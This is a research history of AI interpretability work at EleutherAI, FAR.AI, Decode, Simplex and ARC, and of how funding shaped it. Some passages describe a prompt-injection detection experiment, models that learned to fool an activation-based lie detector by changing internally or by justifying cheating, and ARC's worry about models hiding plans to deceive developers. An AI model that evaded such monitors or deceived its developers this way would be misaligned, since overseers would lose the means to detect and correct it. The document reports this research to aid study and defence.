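EleutherAI took up interpretability in early 2023, within months of Redwood losing confidence in it. Its volunteers had spent the previous two and a half years making language models that anyone could use. They released the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of 2020, and then a series of models. The biggest, GPT-NeoX-20B, was the largest open-source language model in the world for a time in 2022.

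### From releasing models to studying them

Most of EleutherAI's volunteers had other jobs. When it announced that it was becoming a nonprofit, it said that few people could keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour week. Many core members had already left, including two of the three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, who had started Conjecture. The new institute let more than 20 regular contributors do research full-time.

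In the announcement, EleutherAI also explained its change of focus. In 2020, researchers outside the big companies could study a model like GPT-3 only if somebody trained one and released it. By 2023 many more groups were doing that, so EleutherAI felt free to pursue "the research we wanted to use these models for to begin with". It named interpretability, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and learning dynamics (how models change as they train).

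The change was only partly a return to the original plan. In a separate post about its alignment work, EleutherAI recalled that many core members had thought alignment important from the beginning, but had mostly discussed it in a Discord channel while working on other projects. Understanding models was probably one of the reasons for building them, but it became a main line of work only when releasing them was no longer so urgent.

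The new institute also worked on subjects other than interpretability. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* quotes the group as saying that its research had shifted towards "interpretability, alignment, ethics, and evaluation of AIs". EleutherAI's chief engineer, Shivanshu Purohit, told The NonProfit Times that the current focus was on analysing models as they trained and probing them to find out what each part had learned.

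### A plan that expected to change

In its post on alignment, EleutherAI described the field as "very pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers hadn't yet agreed on the basic questions or methods. Someone would propose a promising strategy, then others would find a counterexample that made it look much less promising. So EleutherAI chose not to commit to any one strategy and said it would "pivot when we get new information".

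EleutherAI set conditions for choosing projects. The people involved had to be enthusiastic, and the work must not increase the risk of an AI catastrophe overall. EleutherAI also had to be better placed than anyone else to do the project, or others had to be neglecting it. Interpretability fit these conditions well. EleutherAI had large models and knew how to run them, and it thought ordinary machine learning researchers could pick the subject up easily.

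The plan made it easy to change methods after a bad result, but it didn't specify any result that would count against interpretability as a whole. Timaeus, by contrast, had listed four ways its approach could fail. EleutherAI kept going after disappointing experiments, which is partly what we would expect from its plan, whatever the experiments showed.

Other projects did disappear. The same post described a simulated world, alignment-minetest, for studying problems such as AI agents interfering with their own reward signals. EleutherAI now lists nine research programmes, and none of them is about this.

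### Saving a model while it trains

The best-known product of the change is a set of models made for research. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) described 16 language models in *Pythia*, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one model of each size on the Pile and another on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. They trained each model on about 300 billion tokens and used the same data order for all models trained on the same version of the Pile.

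The team also saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the parameters) for each model. They saved one before training began, one after every 1,000 steps, and ten more during the first 512 steps. If a behaviour appears between two of the later checkpoints, a researcher can look up the 2.1 billion tokens that the model read in between. The team compared this with six other widely used model families, counting the checkpoints of the model with the fewest in each family. GPT-Neo came closest with 30, and none of the others had more than eight.

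Interpretability was part of Pythia's purpose from early on. EleutherAI's tuned lens paper, which came out a month before the Pythia paper, cites it under a working title that included the phrase "a scaling suite for language model interpretability research". The team also kept the design consistent across model sizes, even where they expected this to make the smaller models worse.

The first experiments with Pythia were about behaviour. In one, the team repeated the last 7 per cent of training for four sizes of model, with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. All four then made fewer stereotyped choices on a test that matches pronouns to occupations, and the largest began to favour the less stereotyped answer. Everything else in the training stayed the same, so the pronouns must have caused the difference.

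Another experiment tested whether models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. Several of the researchers expected this, because a model has had less time to integrate recent text with the rest of what it has learned. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread evenly through training, so the team concluded that order made little difference and warned developers that moving sensitive text to the beginning or end wouldn't help.

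Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that other researchers later contradicted that conclusion using better methods, finding that models do memorise late text more. They present this as an example of how the field should work, because the researchers stated their hypothesis first and responded to a null result by improving the test. It is also a reason for caution about other null results, including those from Redwood's search for tasks that needed a model's internals.

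Experiments like these wouldn't count as interpretability under the rule for sorting the six organisations, because they don't use the models' internals. But Pythia let other people study how internals develop. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training. The general method a model used for a task tended to stay the same, while the neurons involved kept changing. An explanation that depends on individual neurons may therefore go out of date if a company keeps training the model, whereas a description of the method may still hold.

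Timaeus also used Pythia models for its spectroscopy, and the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Pythia and similar suites with making systematic studies of training possible. This success doesn't depend on whether EleutherAI's own explanations of networks are good.

### Reading a prediction layer by layer

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the activations it receives, and a final step turns the last layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist applied that final step to the activations from earlier layers, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This technique, the logit lens, gave sensible results for GPT-2. In a sentence about the capital of France, for example, the prediction might change from a general word to "Paris" between earlier and later layers.

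The logit lens worked badly on GPT-Neo, one of EleutherAI's own models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that it failed on several other models too. On two of them, more than half the layers often seemed to predict the token the model had just read. The logit lens also favoured some tokens over others throughout a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, this bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small Pythia model and the largest one differed by only 0.0068 bits.

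The trouble is that a network may represent the same thing differently at different layers, so the final step misreads the earlier ones. The tuned lens adds a translation for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = final step applied to (A × h + b)

where h is the layer's activations, and A and b are numbers that the researchers train. They train them to match the model's own final prediction instead of the correct next token. Otherwise the translation might learn things about language that the model doesn't know, and the lens would give the model credit for them.

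The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and made better predictions on models of up to 20 billion parameters. To check that it relied on information the model used, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the activations that affected the lens most, then removed them one at a time from a Pythia model. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at the layer they reported, where 1 would mean the same order.

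For a second check, Belrose and colleagues borrowed from Redwood's causal scrubbing and replaced part of the activations with values from another input. EleutherAI's researchers were therefore using Redwood's published work just as Redwood's leaders were becoming disillusioned. But they asked only whether the lens and the model responded to the same things, a more modest question than Redwood's, which was whether an explanation accounted for a model's behaviour.

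The team also tried using the lens to detect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the text a model is reading. They gave the 12-billion-parameter Pythia nine sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without a message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded how its predictions changed from layer to layer on normal prompts, then used standard outlier-detection software to flag prompts where the predictions changed in unusual ways.

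On five of the nine tasks, both this method and a simple baseline separated the attacks from the normal prompts perfectly or almost perfectly. The baseline measured how far the middle layer's activations were from their usual values. The lens did better on only one task, scoring 0.81 to the baseline's 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The baseline did clearly better on two others.

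Similar results helped persuade Redwood to stop. Belrose and colleagues instead suggested combining the two methods, because the baseline used detailed information from one layer and the lens used less detailed information from all of them. The tie was not a serious problem for them, since detecting attacks was only one of several uses they had in mind for the lens.

The team also used the lens to study how a model's layers relate to its training. They used checkpoints of the largest Pythia model to find when in training it settled on its answer to each question, then used the lens to find the layer at which the finished model settled on that answer. On all 11 tasks they reported, answers that took longer to learn also tended to take more layers to reach. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66, so the link was quite weak for some tasks.

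The tuned lens paper also shows that our six organisations are not independent cases, since some of those that stayed with interpretability got their interest in it from the same people. The paper's lead researcher, Nora Belrose, worked at both EleutherAI and FAR.AI. Its other contributors included Jacob Steinhardt, who later started Transluce, and Zach Furman, who helped write the paper that introduced Timaeus's local learning coefficient.

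### Taking a concept out

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun, but not that the model uses that information. One way to find out is to remove the information and see what changes. But a clumsy removal will also damage other things, so the model may get worse for reasons unrelated to nouns.

*LEACE* (2023), another EleutherAI project, solved this problem exactly for linear classifiers, which make their decisions from a weighted sum of the activations. It proves that a linear classifier can get no information about a concept from the activations if and only if they have the same average for every class. If the activations average 3 on nouns and 1 on verbs, a linear classifier can use the difference, but if both average 2, it can do no better than giving the same answer every time.

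The method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the activations removes only that part. Earlier methods could also hide a concept from every linear classifier, but they generally changed the activations more than necessary.

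The guarantee doesn't cover more complicated classifiers. Suppose an activation is always 2 on verbs, and on nouns it is 1 half the time and 3 the other half. The averages are equal, so LEACE would change nothing, yet a classifier that checks whether the activation is exactly 2 would never make a mistake. The researchers thought this mattered less than it might seem, because there was evidence that networks store many features linearly.

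A later layer might also reconstruct a concept removed from an earlier one. The researchers therefore applied the method to every layer in turn, which they called concept scrubbing, and used it to measure how much large language models rely on parts of speech. The method comes with a proof, though it answers a much narrower question than how a model processes grammar.

### The same data, different features

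EleutherAI was involved early with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The papers listed on its website include one from 2023 that helped introduce them for language models. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Belrose and two colleagues published a way to label SAE features automatically, around the time Transluce released its neuron descriptions.

As in Transluce's system, a language model writes the descriptions, but EleutherAI's test of them is easier. Its detection score measures only how well a description separates passages that activate the feature from passages that don't, so random guessing should score about 0.5. For two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62.

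Those two SAEs came from an experiment that raised a more serious problem than vague labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained both on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The only difference was the random seed, which sets the numbers an SAE starts with.

If SAEs discover the features that a network really uses, the two SAEs should have found nearly the same ones. To check, Paulo and Belrose matched their features one-to-one, choosing the pairs that made the overall similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both the numbers used to detect it and the numbers used to write it back into the network were close to its partner's.

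Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and only 30 per cent with larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model and found that about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE didn't appear in any of the other eight.

Features that appeared in only one SAE were harder to describe on average, but many had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its nearest match in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. Someone who trained only that other SAE would have had no reason to suspect they were missing the country-name feature.

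Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to prove, for instance, that the model would never lie. That looks much harder if a feature related to lying could be missing from the list because of an unlucky seed. Training more SAEs reveals more features, but after nine attempts the list showed no sign of being nearly complete.

The size of the problem depends partly on the design of the SAE. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with SAE size. An older design, which limits the number of active features in a different way, gave more consistent results. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used that older design and smaller SAEs, had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared.

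Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, but not the only one. Apollo's researchers had also doubted that SAE features were the ones the network itself uses, and had looked for better components. EleutherAI instead kept using SAEs but expected less of them. In 2025, Paulo, Belrose and Stepan Shabalin argued that transcoders were easier to interpret than SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose developed a way to judge SAE features without first writing descriptions of them.

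Transcoders have since shown a similar weakness. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their features were copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most of these models, the copies accounted for around half or more of all feature activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the copies reliably match something in the network, and that the other features vary from one training run to the next.

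Their own numbers suggest a slightly weaker conclusion. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 78 per cent of the features that reappeared with another seed were copies of neurons. In one with a million features, the share was only 48 per cent, so about half of the repeatable features were not copies of neurons. Transcoders were also much better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. Still, the result supports Transluce's decision to build circuits from neurons, and it came from following up a problem that EleutherAI had helped to expose.

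### Why study training at all?

EleutherAI's leaders see findings like these as a reason to study how networks form. In their position paper, Biderman, Khan and colleagues complain that most mechanistic interpretability describes one finished model, and often a single checkpoint. Researchers may then explain in detail something that would have come out differently with another seed, and they won't know unless they look at more than one training run.

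The paper's best example is about neurons in image classifiers that respond to only one class of object. They once looked like an ideal place to start interpreting a network because each had an obvious meaning. Researchers then found that such neurons could make a network perform worse, and later work explained them as leftovers from early in training. Someone who studied only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for an important part of how it recognised objects.

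An untrained network is also a useful control. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs can find plausible features even in networks with random parameters. Some of those features must reflect patterns in the text, since the network hasn't learned anything yet. Sam Marks's test on a scrambled model suggested the opposite, so the result may depend on the model and on what counts as a meaningful feature.

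The position paper measures progress by what people can do with their understanding. They should first be able to predict a property of a model before its training ends, then adjust training if it is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. The paper argues that, so far, researchers can routinely make reliable predictions only about a model's overall loss. It counts interpretability among the more promising areas, mainly because some researchers have watched circuits form and then tested what those circuits do.

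This is close to Timaeus's programme, but EleutherAI isn't committed to a single theory. Its researchers have used probes, SAEs, transcoders and plain statistics, and they could drop any of these without giving up their subject. They have also worked on Timaeus's central idea, since EleutherAI's list includes the 2025 paper that proposed another way to measure the volume of good solutions around a trained network.

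### The programme in late 2026

In 2023, EleutherAI set out in *Interpreting Across Time* to learn how a model's behaviour develops during training, and how developers could encourage or prevent it. Its current programme, the similarly named Interpretability Over Time, covers both behaviour and internal structure. It is one of three programmes in the science group, alongside evaluation and AI for science.

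In early December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page listed a three-person interpretability team led by Belrose, with Paulo and David Johnston as the other members, so the people behind the tuned lens and the SAE experiments are still there. At Apollo, by contrast, the leader of the interpretability team left in the year the programme ended.

Other contributors are no longer listed, including Curt Tigges, who led the study of circuits during training, and Alex Mallen, who worked on the automatic labels. Purohit and Curtis Huebner, who ran the new institute with Biderman in 2023, are also missing. Some contributors may always have been volunteers, and the list doesn't include dates or reasons, but the programme now seems to depend on very few people.

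Those three belong to a team that is also responsible for behavioural safety and open-weight safety. Behavioural safety includes studying when a model's answer reflects what it knows and when it reflects what training has rewarded it for saying. Open-weight safety is the search for safeguards that still work when anyone can download a model and retrain it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes one approach, filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This approach follows naturally from an interest in how training shapes a model, but it doesn't require examining the model's internals.

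EleutherAI's language team, which has seven people besides Biderman, works mainly on evaluation, open data and software for training models. In June 2025 it released the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. Interpretability was always only part of EleutherAI's work, so a disappointing interpretability result didn't put the organisation's future in doubt, as it might have at Timaeus.

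Recent publications suggest that the programme is still active, though they make its work look slightly newer than it is. ML Anthology's *Belrose, Nora*, an index of papers, lists two at the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. One is the study of random seeds and the other is the method for judging SAE features without descriptions, but EleutherAI had made both public in 2025. The team has also been building tools for data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it trained on, much as Timaeus does with its Bayesian influence function.

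Outside researchers continue to use what the team has released. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) cites three sets of EleutherAI's SAEs for Pythia models and the software for training more. Even if the three researchers found nothing new for a year, others could keep using their models and tools, so EleutherAI has a reason to maintain them that doesn't depend on its own results.

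## Do FAR.AI and smaller nonprofits fit the same pattern?

By late 2026, FAR.AI had stopped listing interpretability among its research agendas, so it can no longer be counted, even provisionally, among the nonprofits that stayed with interpretability. It had looked similar to EleutherAI, in that interpretability was one research area among several and so could survive a disappointing result. In 2025, FAR.AI researchers published an unusually detailed explanation of how a small network makes plans.

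### How a network plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had trained probes that could predict the network's future moves from its activations, so they knew it had some kind of plan, but not how it made one.

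The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they called path channels, held parts of the plan. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right. Some of the other 37 channels held the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 had no pattern that the researchers could identify.

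To test the labels, they erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current board. This removes a stored plan without pushing the channel far outside its usual range. Erasing the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other channels. The comparison is a little unfair because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

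They also changed the numbers in path channels to see whether the network would make a different move. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time for the channels that track boxes, slightly better than the 82.5 per cent for the earlier probes, but 53.2 per cent of the time for the channels that track the player, which matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

The network builds its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies to every square. Some kernels mark the first steps of a path next to the boxes and targets. Others extend the paths a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same kernels pass back along the path, so a route that runs into a wall weakens and another can replace it. If a box has two good routes, other kernels make the channels for different directions suppress each other until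 only the stronger route stays active. When the researchers disabled these kernels on a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active.

An explanation at the level of weights should apply to any board. Taufeeque and colleagues used theirs to get a network that had trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. They made the path-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong, so that longer paths would hold together. EleutherAI's experiments with random seeds show why it was worth checking other networks too, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels in four more that had started from different random parameters.

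The study is also relevant to an old worry about AI safety, that a network might learn to use internal reasoning to pursue a goal different from the one its training rewarded. Training penalised this network by 0.1 for every step, but its path channels don't record how long a path is. It tends to choose short routes because they usually connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but a developer would want to know about a similar one in a more powerful system.

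This is a better result than Redwood got from its small language models, but a game with fixed rules and four directions of movement is much simpler than English. Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering, and they left more than a fifth of the channels unlabelled.

### Finding the training data behind a behaviour

FAR.AI also tried to make interpretability useful to people who train models. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a joint project with EleutherAI, presents a method for finding the training examples that cause a model to behave badly. The standard tool, the influence function, estimates how a model's answer would change if one training example had counted for slightly more. It often picks out examples that share words with the answer but not its meaning. The new method instead estimates each example's influence on a direction in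 the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil".

They trained two language models on normal data mixed with bad data, such as insecure code and wrong medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Then they ranked the examples, removed the worst, trained again, and had another language model rate the result. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the most influential 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture.

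The method took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples. Kowal and colleagues showed that a much simpler score approximates it:

score = v · a

where a is the model's activations on an example and v is the direction for the concept. They reached it by dropping parts of the full formula: first the curvature of the loss, then the way a change in the parameters carries over from one example to another, and finally what the model would have written anyway. What remains is essentially a probe, and it took 57 seconds.

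The probe also gave the best result on a set of real conversations. Training on all of them raised the model's score on a conversation test from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on just the 5 per cent that the probe rated safest produced the same conversation score, with an "evil" score of 0.8.

Redwood had also seen simple methods do better than complicated ones. But the probe sometimes failed completely when the bad data looked nothing like the behaviour it caused, as when wrong answers to maths problems made a model "evil". The slower methods were more reliable in those cases. This seems to be the kind of case Redwood had looked for, where a complicated method is worth the trouble.

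### Has FAR.AI left interpretability?

In its *All Publications* list, FAR.AI files six of the 12 items from 2024 under interpretability, and nine of the 31 (29 per cent) dated from January 2025 to February 2026. The share fell because FAR.AI's other output grew faster. From 2024 to 2025, interpretability items rose from six to eight, while all other items rose from six to 17.

The list ends in February 2026, and since then more has changed than the proportions. FAR.AI's research page now lists two agendas, one on deception and one on security and red-teaming (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses). The old address for its interpretability research shows the same two. In January, FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in funding commitments. It named robustness, deception and formal safety cases as work for its larger research team, and mentioned interpretability only in its track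 record.

The deception agenda does use model internals. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a FAR.AI newsletter, describes training models with a penalty based on a lie detector that reads their activations. In a coding exercise, some models learned to avoid the penalty by changing internally so that the detector registered cheating as honest, and others by writing convincing justifications for cheating. Heavy penalties kept the models honest if the researchers also limited how far training could move them from an honest original. In November, according to FAR.AI's *News* page, its researchers released a set of realistic scenarios for testing such detectors on AI agents.

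This is serious white-box research, but the detectors are probes, and using probes isn't enough to qualify under the classification rule. Two researchers behind the earlier work have also left. Heimersheim, who worked on Concept Influence, left the month it came out. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a senior researcher on the Sokoban study, is now an independent researcher working on self-alignment, according to MATS's *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*. Before joining FAR.AI, he worked on causal scrubbing at Redwood, which has also given up interpretability.

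FAR.AI therefore counts as a leaver from 2026, though it hasn't rejected interpretability as Redwood did. Its stated policy is to explore many agendas quickly and expand only the most promising, so dropping one is routine. The heading may also never have meant much, since FAR.AI put its white-box work under model evaluation in its 2023 research update.

The reclassification makes three leavers out of six, so a trait that only Redwood and Apollo share can no longer explain who left.

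### A platform for other people's research

Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a feature or neuron in a language model, see which text activates it, and change its activation to see what happens. A participant in MATS's summer 2024 programme co-founded the organisation. It works through a fiscal sponsor, as Apollo did at first. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) says there are no plans to make money from the site.

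Decode has stayed with interpretability throughout. Posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, run from March 2025 to November 2026 and are all about interpretability tools. The latest is about the addition of 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Decode meets the classification rule if we count software and data as publications, which seems fair for a group that exists to speed up other people's research.

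Decode's position also protects it from the kind of disappointment Redwood had, because it can add new methods if researchers lose faith in an old one. Neuronpedia already hosts sparse autoencoders (SAEs), transcoders, circuit graphs and plain neurons, from groups including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and Apollo. Decode can also host results that are critical of a method. One release on the site accompanies a Stanford paper whose title includes the words "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

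### Predicting the shape of a belief

Like Timaeus, Simplex, which Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded, starts from a mathematical theory. The theory describes what a perfect predictor would have to keep track of. Suppose a hidden machine has three possible states and prints letters with different probabilities in each. Someone who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state, but can hold a belief about it, such as 60 per cent for the first and 20 per cent for each of the others.

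Each belief of this kind is a point in a triangle, with complete uncertainty at the centre and certainty at the corners. Every new letter moves the point, and for one simple machine the possible points form a fractal. In its July 2025 progress report, Simplex stresses that this shape comes from updating beliefs and isn't visible in the letters or in the machine itself.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on such letters and found the shape they had predicted in the models' activations. Because the prediction came first, this is stronger evidence than a pattern noticed and then explained. But human language is far more complex than the output of simple machines. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similar shapes in large language models, with a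 scholarship and computing resources from Simplex.

That April paper is the latest dated evidence of Simplex's activity, and its author is independent. MATS also lists Riechers and Shai as interpretability mentors, with possible projects on SAEs and on how models learn from their prompts. On this evidence, Simplex has stayed with interpretability. It isn't a fully separate case, though, because a co-author of its 2024 paper was at Timaeus.

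### Explanations that have to beat sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how to explain a network's behaviour precisely enough to calculate with the explanation. A mathematical proof that a network is safe would be ideal, but ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that proving something has no hidden pattern is very hard. For example, mathematicians expect every digit to appear equally often in π, but a proof has long seemed out of reach. In its heuristic explanations, ARC assumes that there is no pattern until someone finds one.

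Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* says ARC's current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling, which means running the network many times and counting the results. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion runs, a million runs will almost certainly miss it, but an explanation of how the model works might still give a good estimate of how often it happens. ARC's research problem is therefore to beat a simpler method, which Redwood struggled to do.

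In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano explains why he has come back as ARC's executive director. He wants to find explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict behaviour in new situations, and then use those predictions to train safer models. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, which he thinks is less likely than not.

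Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. He thinks the attempt is worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of AI systems taking over, and because other methods might all fail together. If ARC's approach is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

One objection is that a model's plans to deceive its developers might not improve its performance in training, so a search for explanations of that performance could miss them. Explaining everything else in the model as well would take too much effort. This problem came up in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, and a researcher who had returned to ARC later replied only that the answers are much clearer in 2026 than in 2025.

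ARC is the hardest of the smaller groups to classify. It explains behaviour by studying internal workings, which is what interpretability means here, and Christiano considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability "quite similar" to its agenda. But ARC doesn't call its programme interpretability, so on a strict reading it doesn't meet the rule. It has changed how it measures success but is still looking for explanations.

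### Programmes that drop out of sight

A list of the nonprofits doing interpretability today leaves out those that stopped, so an older list is a better starting point. "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a January 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, had authors from Apollo, Decode, EleutherAI and FAR.AI. Two of those four organisations have since dropped their interpretability programmes. Timaeus, Transluce and Simplex were also doing interpretability at the time, so two out of seven dropped their programmes in less than two years.

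Even this is probably too favourable. People who write a survey of a field's open problems tend to be committed to it, and a small group that ran out of money in 2023 would have closed before the survey appeared. None of the organisations in this comparison has simply closed. Small research groups do close, often without explaining why, so the comparison is probably missing some.

Apollo is the only one of these nonprofits to have become a company, but companies have also hired researchers such as Sharkey and Heimersheim. Sharkey's new employer, Goodfire, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). A nonprofit's programme can therefore end while its researchers continue the work elsewhere. Redwood, by contrast, concluded that the work wasn't worth its time.

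## Did funding separate the two groups?

Redwood had plenty of money when it gave up interpretability, while Timaeus kept going with only a few months of funding. A shortage of money alone therefore can't explain who left, but funding could have mattered less directly. A nonprofit might follow the views of its main funder, or keep a programme going because its grant covers only that work. It might also drop slow research when money runs low, or move towards work that customers will pay for.

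### One funder paid for both groups

Redwood depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.42 million in four grants in 2021, $10.7 million in August 2022 to cover 18 months, and $5.3 million in 2023. Not all of this $25.4 million paid for research, because Redwood also ran Constellation, an office shared by several AI safety groups. Future of Life Institute's *Redwood Research Group, Inc* (2023) lists a much smaller grant of $500,000.

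Open Philanthropy funded new interpretability work after Redwood had ended its own interpretability programme, which suggests that Redwood didn't leave because Open Philanthropy had lost faith in the field. Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates both Redwood's $5.3 million and a grant of $1,535,480 to Apollo to June 2023. Apollo was then only a month old, and Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) describes its planned research as having "a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive".

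The same grantmaker has also funded EleutherAI, FAR.AI and Timaeus. It has therefore funded at least five of the six organisations, including all three that dropped interpretability. The possible exception is Transluce, which names Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures among its supporters in *Our Purpose*.

Having several funders didn't keep an organisation in interpretability either. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an industry body. FAR.AI says this mix protects its independence, but it stopped listing interpretability as a research agenda later that year.

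Timaeus, by contrast, began without funding from Open Philanthropy. According to Manifund (2026), it started with $143,000 from donors on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It has since joined Resolution, a new organisation whose only funder at first will be Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

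Open Philanthropy could have influenced Redwood privately, since one of its chief executives sat on Redwood's board and published grants don't record private advice. Redwood has also done well since it left interpretability. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces more than $70 million for Redwood over two years and praises its work on AI control. But Redwood's leaders couldn't have counted on that support in 2022.

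The table lists the main sums that the organisations and their funders have published. Runway is how long an organisation could keep operating on the money it has.

| Organisation | Main published funding | Tied to interpretability? | Other income and runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | Open Philanthropy: $9.42 million (2021), $10.7 million (2022), $5.3 million (2023). Coefficient Giving: over $70 million for two years (2026) | No. The grants from 2021 to 2023 were general support | The 2022 grant covered 18 months |
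| Apollo | Open Philanthropy: $1.54 million (2023), $2.18 million (undated). Investors: undisclosed sum (announced 2026) | The first grant named it as a focus | Contracts with governments and AI companies. Nine months' runway in late 2024 |
| Timaeus | Manifund donors: $143,000 (2023), $80,680 (from 2024). Survival and Flourishing Fund: $455,000 (2023). Coefficient Giving: about $3.5 million (2025) | Mostly support for its own programme | Six months' runway in mid-2024 |
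| Transluce | Fundraising target of $11 million (late 2025) | No known restriction | About 20 per cent of funding earned |
| EleutherAI | Open Philanthropy: $2.64 million over four years (undated). Hugging Face and Stability AI: undisclosed sums | Yes, all the Open Philanthropy money | The grant covers four years |
| FAR.AI | Several funders: over $30 million in commitments (2025) | Only $150,000, in two earlier grants | Some income from its shared office |

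### Grants that paid only for interpretability

EleutherAI is the best example of a restricted grant keeping a programme going. Open Philanthropy gave it $2,642,273 over four years, or about $660,000 a year, for Nora Belrose to do interpretability research and hire people to help. In a 2024 budget, Timaeus allowed the equivalent of about $157,000 a year for each full-time researcher. At that rate, EleutherAI's grant would pay for four people, and its interpretability team has three.

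EleutherAI couldn't simply spend this money on open data if it lost interest in interpretability. Redwood's grants were for general support, so it could change research topics without asking its main funder to rewrite them.

A restricted grant may reflect an organisation's existing plans. EleutherAI had announced its move into interpretability in early 2023, and its discussions with Open Philanthropy covered work it had already done, including the tuned lens. The grant helps explain how a small team survived in an organisation with many other interests, but not why EleutherAI took up the subject.

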